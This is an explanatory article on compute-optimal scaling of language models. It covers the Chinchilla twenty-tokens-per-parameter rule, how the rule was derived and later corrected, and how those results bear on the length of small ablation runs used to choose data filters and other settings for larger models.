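# Compute-optimal training of language models and the length of ablation runs

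## Model size, training length and ablation runs

Compute-optimal training means dividing a fixed amount of computation between a language model's size and the amount of text it trains on, so that the model predicts text as well as that computation allows. The best-known rule for this division comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind. They found that size and text should grow in equal proportion, at about twenty tokens (roughly, word fragments) for every parameter (adjustable number) in the model. The rule is now called Chinchilla, after a model they built using it.

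Hoffmann and colleagues intended their rule for people about to train one large model. Developers now also use it to decide how long to train the small models they compare when making many of the choices behind a large one. They commonly train these small models on twenty tokens per parameter. This is a convention, and the 2022 finding doesn't guarantee that the option that does best in such an experiment will also do best in a run with ten or a hundred times as many tokens per parameter.

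### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model computes a probability for every token that might come next in a text. Its parameters are the numbers it uses in that computation, and training adjusts them. Researchers write the number of parameters as N, but they don't all include the same parameters in the count. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI left out the embeddings, the parameters that only encode the vocabulary and the position of each token, because their fits were cleaner without them. Leaving them out changes N substantially in a small model but hardly at all in a very large one. For example, a model whose internal vectors are 768 numbers long may have only 125 million parameters in total, and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens takes up about 39 million of them.

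Tokens are words or pieces of words, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. The web text Kaplan and colleagues used had 1.4 tokens per word, so 20 billion tokens is about 14 billion words.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text and measured in nats. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the right token, and a loss of 2 nats to about 14%. The loss cannot reach zero, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. In the fits of Kaplan and colleagues, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only about 5% when nothing else holds the model back. The losses of two versions of a small model that differ in one detail will usually differ by much less than that.

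Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues derived the usual estimate. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, or 4N. The total is 6N per token, and so

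C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2×10¹⁰ = 1.2×10²⁰ FLOP. This estimate omits the computation that grows with context length, which is minor unless the context is very long compared with the model's width.

If the number of tokens is always twenty times the number of parameters, the formula becomes C ≈ 120N², and a model twice as large takes four times as much compute to train. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark for comparing training texts, gives training times in hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. At this ratio, a model with 412 million parameters takes 26 hours and one with 6.9 billion takes 3,700. This steep rise is the main reason researchers test ideas on small models.

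### Testing a text filter on a small model

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), from Hugging Face, a company that builds and hosts open models, provides a good example of such a test. The team was assembling training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and wanted rules for removing bad pages. They measured more than fifty statistics on a better and a worse version of one old crawl and looked for differences between the two. This gave them sixteen candidate filters, one of which discards any document in which 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation.

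The ablation runs tested each filter by comparing models trained on text with and without the new filter. Every model had 1.71 billion parameters and was trained on about 28 billion tokens, with the same architecture and training settings. To reduce the effect of chance, two models were trained on each version of the data, with different random samples of the text and different starting values, and their scores on eight question-answering and reasoning benchmarks were averaged. The three best filters together removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the combined score by about 1%.

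Each of these is an ablation run, a training run that changes one choice and keeps the rest fixed, so that any difference in the outcome beyond chance comes from that choice. "Ablation" once meant removing a component to see what it had contributed, but researchers now use the word for additions and replacements too. The 1.71-billion-parameter model is a proxy model, which a team trains to decide something about a larger model. The larger model's training run is called the target run. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that data teams at the leading AI companies routinely work this way, but that researchers have only a limited understanding of when the conclusions transfer.

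A proxy can be the same size as the target model and differ only in training length. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of building SmolLM3, describes tests that trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, compared with 11 trillion in the final run. Hugging Face also ran tests on a model of about 1 billion parameters, trained on 45 billion tokens. Full-size tests are impractical for the very largest models. For the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, for example, the Chinese developer Moonshot ran some of its tests on a model with 3 billion parameters.

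### Two senses of "short"

The tokens-per-parameter ratio, D divided by N, measures how long a model trains for its size. Li and colleagues express it as a "Chinchilla multiplier", in which 1x is twenty tokens per parameter and 2x is forty. Below 1x, a model is undertrained, meaning the same compute would have given a lower loss with a smaller model and more text. At 1x, the split is compute-optimal, as far as the 2022 estimate holds. Above 1x, the model is overtrained, usually deliberately.

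An ablation run can be short for the size of its model. For example, training a model of 1 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens uses 3×10¹⁹ FLOP and gives five tokens per parameter, or 0.25x. The same compute could train a model of 500 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or 1x, and by the 2022 rule the smaller model should reach a lower loss.

A run can also be compute-optimal and still be much shorter than the run it informs. Suppose the team continues the 1-billion-parameter model to 20 billion tokens, which is 1x, and uses the result to choose text for SmolLM3. The test run then has 20 tokens per parameter, while the target run has about 3,700. The test used its compute efficiently, but it covers only about the first 0.5% of the training that each parameter of the target gets. Extending the test to 1x makes it long enough to be compute-optimal but brings it little closer to the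 length of the target run. The term "compute-optimal" therefore describes how well an ablation used its own budget, not how closely it resembles its target.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 0.09x |
| FineWeb filter test | 1.71 billion | 28 billion | 16 | 0.8x |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1x |
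| SmolLM3 ablation, full size | 3 billion | 100 billion | 33 | 1.7x |
| FineWeb confirmation run | 1.71 billion | 350 billion | 205 | 10x |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 | 180x |

Penedo and colleagues describe their 28 billion tokens as roughly the Chinchilla-optimal amount, which is fair, since it is 0.8 times that amount. They evidently did not think this was enough for every test, because they used runs of 350 billion tokens to check the cumulative effect of their filtering steps.

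When the test and target runs are both trained at 1x, the test uses a smaller model but the same compute-optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters. Four of the five scales in *DataComp-LM* are at 1x, with models from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Agreement between these scales is evidence that a ranking of datasets holds across model sizes, but it doesn't directly show whether the ranking holds at other ratios.

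The ratio also depends on which parameters are counted in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token. The research group Epoch AI lists both total and active parameters for open models in its table *training tokens per parameter*. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model from December 2024, had 22 training tokens per parameter and 400 per active parameter. Training compute depends on the active count, so the larger figure is the natural one to compare with an ordinary model's ratio, but the 2022 experiments that produced the ratio of twenty used only ordinary models.

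### Practice before 2022

GPT-3 is at the top of the table because its developers followed the best advice of the time, which came from Kaplan and colleagues. They had trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, fitted curves to the losses, and concluded that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73, and the best amount of text only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on about 1.9 times as much text, so the number of tokens per parameter falls by a factor of nearly three. Kaplan and colleagues had found that larger models learn more from each token, and inferred that it was most efficient to train a very large model and stop long before its loss levelled off.

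*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, cites this analysis as the reason for training much larger models on many fewer tokens than was usual. Other laboratories did much the same. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, the largest of the group, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated that a model of GPT-3's size needed about 3.7 trillion tokens, roughly twelve times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. They had set up their experiments differently from the team behind the earlier analysis.

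Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, down to 125 million parameters, and gave all eight models 300 billion tokens each. The smallest got 2,400 tokens per parameter (120x), which is 1,400 times as many as the largest. A comparison of the eight models therefore varies the ratio of tokens to parameters as well as size. The same thing happens in current ablations. *TBDFiltering* (2026), a study of another text filter, tested it on models of 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters with 172 billion tokens each, so the ratio was about 32x for the smallest and about 2x for the largest.

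### How long to train a test model

Since 2022 target runs have moved far past 1x. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported in August 2025 that training data per active parameter was growing by a factor of 3.1 a year, and that recent models were at about twenty times the Chinchilla ratio. Developers train past the ratio because the 2022 rule counts only training compute. A model also needs about 2N operations for every token it processes afterwards, so a smaller model uses less compute on each one. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) calculates that a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model, and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens in use, can cut total compute by 28% by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times the data. Small models go furthest past the ratio. For example, a *synthetic pretraining tracker* last updated in February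 2026 lists the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 at 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter.

No one can routinely run ablations at such ratios. At SmolLM3's ratio, one FineWeb filter test would need over 6 trillion tokens and about a third of SmolLM3's compute, so testing all sixteen filters once would take about five times the compute of SmolLM3. Even short runs use a lot of compute in total. Hugging Face ran more than a hundred ablations for SmolLM3, which together with debugging took 161,280 GPU hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. With a fixed compute budget, longer tests mean fewer tests, so the practical question is how far beyond 1x, if at all, the extra length makes the results more reliable.

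An ablation run shows only that one option beat another by a certain amount at a particular model size, after a particular number of tokens and with particular settings. A team choosing a filter needs only the order of the options to hold in the target run, but predicting that the filter will save a fifth of the compute there also requires the size of the gain to hold. The gain can shrink a great deal without the order changing.

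Hugging Face says from experience that a change that hurts at small scale can be ruled out with confidence, while a change that helps should be tested on a reasonable number of tokens before anyone relies on it. The advice about helpful changes is sound, but the advice about harmful ones is probably too confident, because some options start slowly. Hoffmann and colleagues give an example in a footnote on optimizers, the procedures that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters. A model trained with the optimizer AdamW overtook one trained with the older Adam only about 80% of the way through the run, and finished notably better. A comparison halfway through would have favoured Adam. Separate runs planned to be half as long might have given a different result, because the size of the updates would have followed a different schedule.

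## How the 2022 study arrived at twenty tokens per parameter

A laboratory usually knows in advance how many chips it will have and for how long, and it can train its largest model only once. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore treated the compute C as fixed. Choosing a model size N then also determines the number of tokens D, because 6 × N × D must equal C. They wanted to know which pair of N and D gives the lowest final loss, and how the best pair changes as C grows.

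Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, which had from about 70 million to 16 billion parameters, embeddings included. The models trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of English web pages, books, news articles and code. Most had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of the models that Kaplan and colleagues used had fewer than 100 million. The team also trained models of the same size on several different amounts of text. They measured loss on the training text itself, which is fair when almost all of the text is used only once, because each new batch is then new to the model. From these runs they estimated, in three ways, the best combination of model size and number of training tokens for a given amount of compute.

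### The lower envelope of the training curves

Suppose that models of three sizes have each used 10²⁰ FLOP in training. The model with 250 million parameters has trained on 67 billion tokens, the one with 1 billion parameters on 17 billion, and the one with 5 billion parameters on 3.3 billion. The model with the lowest loss has the best of the three sizes for that amount of compute. Small models lead at low compute because they process more tokens per FLOP, and larger ones overtake them as compute increases. On a chart of loss against compute, the lower envelope of the curves shows the lowest loss that any run reached at each amount of compute.

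Hoffmann and colleagues traced this envelope for models of up to 10 billion parameters. They trained each size four times, with planned lengths spanning a factor of 16, and let the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) fall tenfold over the planned length. They smoothed the loss curves and interpolated between the recorded points to estimate the loss at any amount of compute. At 1,500 values of compute, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and the number of tokens it had processed. Fitting straight lines to these points on logarithmic axes gave N ∝ C^0.50 and D ∝ C^0.50, where ∝ means "is proportional to".

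Neighbouring points often come from the same run, so the 1,500 points represent fewer than 1,500 experiments. A point from the middle of a run also overstates the loss achievable with that much training, because a model halfway through its learning-rate schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ended there. Training each model size for four different lengths largely solved this problem, and all the points on the envelope came from the last 15% of their runs.

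### Curves of equal compute

The isoFLOP method uses only finished runs. The team chose nine compute budgets, from 6×10¹⁸ to 3×10²¹ FLOP, and at each budget trained models of many sizes on as many tokens as the budget allowed. Plotting final loss against model size at one budget gives a U-shaped curve. Loss rises on the left because the models are too small to make good use of all their training tokens, and on the right because the models are so large that the budget runs out before they have trained on enough tokens.

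For each of nine compute budgets, the 2022 study fitted a parabola to loss against the logarithm of model size and took its lowest point as the best size. Power laws fitted to the nine results gave N ∝ C^0.49 and D ∝ C^0.51, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the compute. Repeating this with four budgets on each of two other datasets gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.50 for C4, a collection of web text, and 0.53 and 0.47 for GitHub code.

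This method is easy to carry out and has probably become the most popular of the three, according to Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*. But it fits a symmetrical parabola to a valley that generally isn't symmetrical. In noise-free simulations based on the loss formula published in 2022, Czech and colleagues found that the parabola's lowest point misses the true one by the same factor at every budget, so the exponents come out right but the level of the line is slightly wrong. The predicted number of tokens was off by 0.3% when the tested sizes lay within a factor of two of the best one, and by 5.1% when they lay within a factor of sixteen. Errors can be larger when the tested sizes aren't centred on the valley, and if the centring gets worse as budgets grow, the exponents change too. Czech and colleagues see signs of this in the 2022 curves.

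### A formula for the loss

For the last method, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to the final losses of all these runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited training text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Doubling the parameters therefore reduces A/N^α by about 21%, and doubling the tokens reduces B/D^β by about 18%.

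To find the constants, the team minimised the Huber loss between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. The Huber loss gives less weight to outliers than squared error does. Because this kind of search can get stuck on a poor answer, they repeated it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls the grid's limits and spacing entirely heuristic.

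The formula can reproduce an isoFLOP curve, as the table below shows for a budget of 1.2×10²⁰ FLOP, about what a 1-billion-parameter model uses at 1x. The table uses more precise constants (E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849), which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered from comments in the 2022 paper's source file (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024).

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
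|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 80 billion | 320 | 0.576 | 0.322 | 2.591 |
| 500 million | 40 billion | 80 | 0.455 | 0.392 | 2.540 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 | 0.360 | 0.477 | 2.531 |
| 2 billion | 10 billion | 5 | 0.284 | 0.581 | 2.559 |
| 4 billion | 5 billion | 1.25 | 0.225 | 0.708 | 2.627 |

The loss curve is very flat near its minimum. For the same compute, halving the model from 1 billion to 500 million parameters quadruples the ratio of tokens to parameters but raises the loss by only 0.01 nats, or about 0.02 nats with the corrected constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted later. Either increase is about the same as that from losing a tenth of the compute. Because the curve is so flat, even small errors in the measured losses can move the estimated minimum a long way. A team planning a test run can also depart a good deal from the optimal ratio with little increase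 in loss.

### The best split under the formula

The formula makes it possible to work out the best split directly. Since C = 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), and the loss becomes a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β.

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel, which means where the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that condition by N gives

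α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The left side is proportional to how much the loss falls with 1% more parameters, and the right side to how much it falls with 1% more tokens. Both changes require the same amount of extra compute. If one reduced the loss more than the other, the team could improve the model by shifting compute towards it, so at the best split the two reductions must be equal.

Solving for N and D gives

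N = G × (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^b,

with a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). Dividing D by N gives the optimal ratio:

D/N = (1/G²) × (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β)).

If α equals β, the exponent on C/6 is zero, so the optimal ratio is (B/A)^(1/α) for every compute budget. If α is larger than β, doubling the tokens shrinks the token term by a smaller share than doubling the parameters shrinks the parameter term. D then has to grow faster than N to keep the two sides balanced, so the ratio rises with compute. If α is smaller than β, the ratio falls as compute grows.

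When the two exponents are equal, the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters is constant, but it still depends on A and B. With both exponents at 0.34, a 10% error in B/A changes the ratio by about a third. Researchers can therefore be fairly sure that parameters and tokens should grow together and still be unsure whether the right ratio is fifteen or thirty.

In the published fit, α is somewhat larger than β, which gives exponents of 0.46 for N and 0.54 for D. Each tenfold increase in compute raises the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters by about 22%. For the compute used to train Gopher, which Hoffmann and colleagues put at 5.76×10²³ FLOP, the formula gives 40 billion parameters and about 2.4 trillion tokens, or 59 tokens per parameter. This calculation needs the more precise constants, because rounding α to 0.34 and β to 0.28 changes the result to 32 billion parameters and more than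 90 tokens per parameter.

### Where the number twenty comes from

| Method | Exponent for N | Exponent for D | Best size for Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower envelope | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion |
| IsoFLOP curves | 0.49 | 0.51 | 63 billion |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | – |

All three methods contradict the earlier advice to put most additional compute into model size. The figure of twenty depends on the positions of the fitted lines as well as on the exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues used those lines to tabulate the best number of tokens for models of various sizes. The next table gives some of their rows, with tokens per parameter in brackets.

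| Parameters | Lower envelope | IsoFLOP curves | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 8.0 billion (20) | 7.7 billion (19) | 9.2 billion (23) |
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion (20) | 20.0 billion (20) | 27.1 billion (27) |
| 10 billion | 205.1 billion (21) | 219.5 billion (22) | 410.1 billion (41) |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion (22) | 1.7 trillion (25) | 4.1 trillion (61) |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion (21) | 26.5 trillion (27) | 94.1 trillion (94) |

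Twenty tokens per parameter fits the envelope column well. It also fits the isoFLOP column up to about 10 billion parameters, above which the small difference between the exponents 0.49 and 0.51 starts to move the ratio noticeably away from twenty. It fits the formula column only for the smallest models. Hoffmann and colleagues thought the formula gave smaller models because the Huber loss treated many of the low-compute runs as outliers, so the fit depended more on the high-compute ones. Besiroglu and colleagues later found a simpler cause, that the fitting program had stopped too early. After they corrected this, the formula also gave about twenty.

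The parameter counts behind the twenty-to-one ratio are a little uncertain. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the sizes of all fifty models listed in the 2022 paper from their published dimensions, and found that they differed from the stated sizes by up to 15.2%. They then refitted the formula with three versions of the counts, and the optimal ratio stayed close to twenty each time.

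The upper rows of the table matter most for planning small test runs, and they are also the most reliable. FineWeb's filter tests each used about 3×10²⁰ FLOP, well inside the range of the nine isoFLOP budgets. All three methods give between 19 and 27 tokens per parameter for models of 400 million to 1 billion parameters. Gopher's budget, however, is about 190 times the largest isoFLOP budget. The team resampled their data and estimated that the isoFLOP exponent for N lay between 0.462 and 0.534. Over a 190-fold increase in compute, that range alone could change a ratio of 20 to anything from 14 to 30.

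### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues first checked their result on a small scale by training two models with 10²¹ FLOP each. One was close to the 4.68 billion parameters that the rule from Kaplan and colleagues gives for that budget, and the other was close to the 2.86 billion that the envelope method gives. They used the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width for both. The smaller model was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter and the larger on about 7, and the smaller model had the lower final loss.

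The large test used the compute budget of Gopher, the 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had trained on only 1.1 tokens per parameter. The three methods gave a best size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters for this budget. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, citing computational efficiency and the size of their dataset. A 40-billion-parameter model would have needed about 2.4 trillion tokens, which is roughly all the text in MassiveText according to *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021).

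The resulting model, Chinchilla, did better than Gopher on almost every test. On MMLU, a set of exam-style multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly against Gopher's 60.0%, and it scored higher in 51 subjects. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench benchmark, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. It also had a lower loss on every part of the Pile, a public collection of texts for testing language models. The team put less weight on this result because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which made its training data more likely to include some of the test passages.

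By the 6ND formula, Chinchilla used 5.9×10²³ FLOP of training compute, 17% more than Gopher's 5.0×10²³. A table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 325 billion training tokens for Gopher and puts the two budgets within about 3% of each other. The difference matters little in either case. The fitted formula predicts a loss 0.046 nats lower for Chinchilla than for Gopher, and 17% more compute accounts for only about 0.005 of that.

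More seriously, the comparison changed more than the model's size and the amount of text. Chinchilla used the optimizer AdamW where Gopher had used Adam, kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training, and had a slightly different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and mix of data. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new optimizer and the more precise copy on a model of 680 million parameters, and the new setup clearly did better. Some of Chinchilla's lead therefore probably came from these changes, which makes the small comparison at 10²¹ FLOP the cleaner experiment.

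The large test also provides little evidence about the exact ratio. It showed that 20 tokens per parameter worked better than about 1, but it doesn't distinguish 20 from 10 or 60. The fitted formula predicts a loss of 1.921 for Chinchilla and 1.918 for the supposedly ideal 40-billion-parameter model, a difference that one run of each could hardly have detected. The test does establish that Gopher was much too large for its compute, and that the methods worked well enough far beyond the range in which the team had measured.

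### Limits of the estimate and the meaning of "optimal"

Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable large-scale runs, Chinchilla and Gopher, with none in between, and that they trained Chinchilla only once.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" assumes that the best model size, plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, follows a straight line, but the paper's own data bend. Separate lines fitted to the first, middle and last thirds of the points on the envelope gave different predictions, and the later points favoured smaller models. If the bend continues, the best models for very large budgets are smaller than the paper's tables suggest, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is above twenty.

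The last limitation is that the runs behind the estimate used less than one pass over the data, so they don't show what happens when a developer runs out of new text and has to repeat it. Chinchilla itself was trained on some repeated text, with about 1.2 passes over the web pages in MassiveText and 3.4 over Wikipedia.

"Optimal" here means only the lowest loss for the training compute spent, so a model trained with more compute can be better without being optimal. In *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) discuss PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 768 billion tokens, or only 1.4 tokens per parameter. PaLM beat Chinchilla on a range of tasks because it used about five times the compute, and their methods predict that it would do so even if both were trained on the same data. They estimate that the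 optimal model for PaLM's compute would have had 140 billion parameters and been trained on 3 trillion tokens.

The definition also leaves out the compute needed to run the finished model, which is why developers now train on more than twenty tokens per parameter. It leaves out training time as well. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that a model larger than the optimal size needs fewer training steps to reach the same loss, so a team with enough chips may use more compute to finish sooner.

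The formula's most important omission for ablation runs is that it predicts a model's loss but not which of two options will do better in a comparison. A model with 500 million parameters trained on 80 tokens per parameter has almost the same loss as one with 1 billion trained on 20, but the formula gives no reason to expect that the two would rank a pair of datasets or optimizers in the same order.

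## Why later studies find other ratios

Since 2022, researchers have reported best ratios of about 8 to about 60 tokens per parameter. Some of this spread reflects real differences in data and training methods. The rest comes from how each team counted parameters, tuned its small models and fitted its curves. Even within the 2022 study, the fitted formula gave 61 tokens per parameter at 67 billion parameters, more than twice what the other two methods gave.

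### The unfinished fit in the 2022 study

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the 61 to the fitting program. They reconstructed the original data from a scatter plot in which the colour of each point shows the loss of one run. Reading positions and colours from the figure's file gave them 245 runs, with each loss accurate to about 0.01. They set aside five runs with very little text for their size and unexplained high losses, and fitted the same formula to the other 240:

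L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The important change is in β, the exponent for text, which rises from 0.285 to 0.366, nearly equal to α. With the new constants, the formula for the best split gives about 23 tokens per parameter at 1.2×10²⁰ FLOP and about 18 at Gopher's budget, so the third method now agrees with the other two.

Hoffmann and colleagues had mistakenly averaged the fitting error over their runs instead of adding it up. With more than 400 runs, the average is hundreds of times smaller than the sum, so the remaining improvements became tiny enough that the fitting program stopped too early. One of the lead authors later confirmed this. The same mistake explains why the published interval for the exponent of N was so narrow, from 0.454 to 0.455. When the team resampled their data to estimate the uncertainty, each new fit also stopped early, close to its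 starting point, so all the fits gave similar results. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would need about 600,000 training runs.

The corrected fit is much less certain. In it, the optimal number of parameters, N, grows as compute to the power 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.02. An exponent of 0.513 means the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls by about 6% for each tenfold increase in compute, but an exponent one standard error lower would make it rise slightly. The 2022 runs therefore support a ratio near twenty but don't show whether it changes with compute.

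### Why the 2020 rule was so different

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan and colleagues recommended such large models because they had used one long learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found that this explains little of the gap. They reproduced the 2020 result, then changed one part of the setup after another. They analysed more than 900 training runs, using models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, which comes from Common Crawl. The last column gives the range of best ratios across budgets from about 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁹ FLOP.

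| Setup | Exponent for N | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| As in the 2020 study | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warm-up also shortened | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The output layer turns the model's last internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their parameter count along with the embeddings, although it takes real computation. Leaving it out understates the computation per token by about 10% in the largest model that Porian and colleagues trained and by about 90% in the smallest.

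Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. At twenty tokens per parameter, a 50-million-parameter model would train on only 1 billion tokens and finish before the warm-up ended. Small models therefore did better with more text than they would otherwise have needed, because the extra text got them past the warm-up. Porian and colleagues replaced the fixed length with one token of warm-up per parameter.

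The final correction concerns the optimizer settings, above all the batch size, which is the number of tokens the model processes between updates. The 2020 study used about half a million tokens per batch. With batches that large, a small model trained for its best length gets only a few hundred updates, which is probably too few. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size and learning rate separately for each model size. They also raised β₂, which controls how long AdamW averages past gradients, because small batches give noisier gradients. With these settings the exponent was 0.50, even though the learning rate stayed constant after warm-up. On OpenWebText2, the other collection, it was 0.52, with best ratios between 11 and 22.

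Kaplan and colleagues knew that their batches were too large for small models. Their losses gave an exponent of 0.88, and the 0.73 they recommended already included a correction for batch size, which they calculated after training. Porian and colleagues got 0.72 when they reproduced that adjusted result.

All three errors were worst for the smallest models and made them appear to need more tokens per parameter than they do, so the best ratio seemed to fall as compute grew, as the 2020 rule implies. Anyone who measures the ratio with small models risks the same errors.

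### How much miscounting the result can bear

Schaeffer and colleagues asked how wrong the parameter counts in the 2022 study could have been without changing its conclusion. They deliberately distorted the counts in four ways and refitted the formula each time.

Multiplying every parameter count by the same factor changes the ratio but leaves its trend flat. By the formula for the best split, recording every model as 10% larger than it is lowers the ratio by about 10%. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model is more harmful because it changes the counts of small models by a larger share. The smallest model in the study has 42 million parameters, and Schaeffer and colleagues added or subtracted between 4 million and 40 million. Over that range, α went from 0.20 to 0.48. Subtracting parameters made the best ratio fall with compute, and adding them made it rise. Leaving out the embeddings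 or the output layer is roughly equivalent to subtracting a fixed number, which fits the falling ratio found in 2020.

A third distortion stretched or compressed the range of model sizes. Stretching it, so that large models counted as larger and small ones as smaller, also made the ratio fall with compute, while compressing it made the ratio rise. Random errors in the counts mostly widened the uncertainty, but they also raised the ratio somewhat.

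Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the 2022 result is robust. This is fair for the ratio's value near the compute budgets the 2022 team used. The ratio's trend across budgets is less robust, because a modest error that varies with model size can tilt it either way, and the tilt matters more the further a team extrapolates.

### Ratios measured since 2022

Several of the newer figures come from *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), in which Liu and Gore refitted three existing collections of runs: the reconstructed 2022 data; Farseer, a public set of 404 runs with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters; and Pythia, a family of eight open models with up to 12 billion parameters. They set both exponents to one third, for theoretical reasons given below.

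The lowest figures come from nanochat, a small open-source program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for training a chatbot from scratch. In January 2026 Karpathy reported a best ratio of about 8 at every budget tested, according to Blockchain News' *Karpathy Reveals nanochat Scaling-Law Breakthrough*. The default ratio in a public copy of the training script, *base_train.py*, is 10.5.

| Training text or model family | Models and method | Best tokens per parameter | Source |
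|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveText | Up to 16 billion parameters, envelope and isoFLOP methods | About 20 | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| MassiveText | Same runs, corrected fit | 18 to 23 | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| MassiveText | Same runs, exponents fixed | 24 or 36 | Liu and Gore |
| RefinedWeb | 5 million to 901 million parameters, tuned by size | 14 to 16 | Porian and colleagues |
| OpenWebText2 | Same models and settings | 11 to 22 | Porian and colleagues |
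| Farseer | 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters, exponents fixed | 21 | Liu and Gore |
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion parameters, exponents fixed | 60 ± 38 | Liu and Gore |
| nanochat | Program default, embeddings not counted | 10.5 | nanochat |

Liu and Gore's two figures for MassiveText show how loosely the data determine the ratio. One of their formulas treats a model's width and depth separately and gives 36. The other uses only the number of parameters, and its constants give 24. The Pythia figure is too uncertain to rule out 20, and Liu and Gore suggest that Pythia's large, constant batch size may have raised it, which would be the same fault that distorted the 2020 study.

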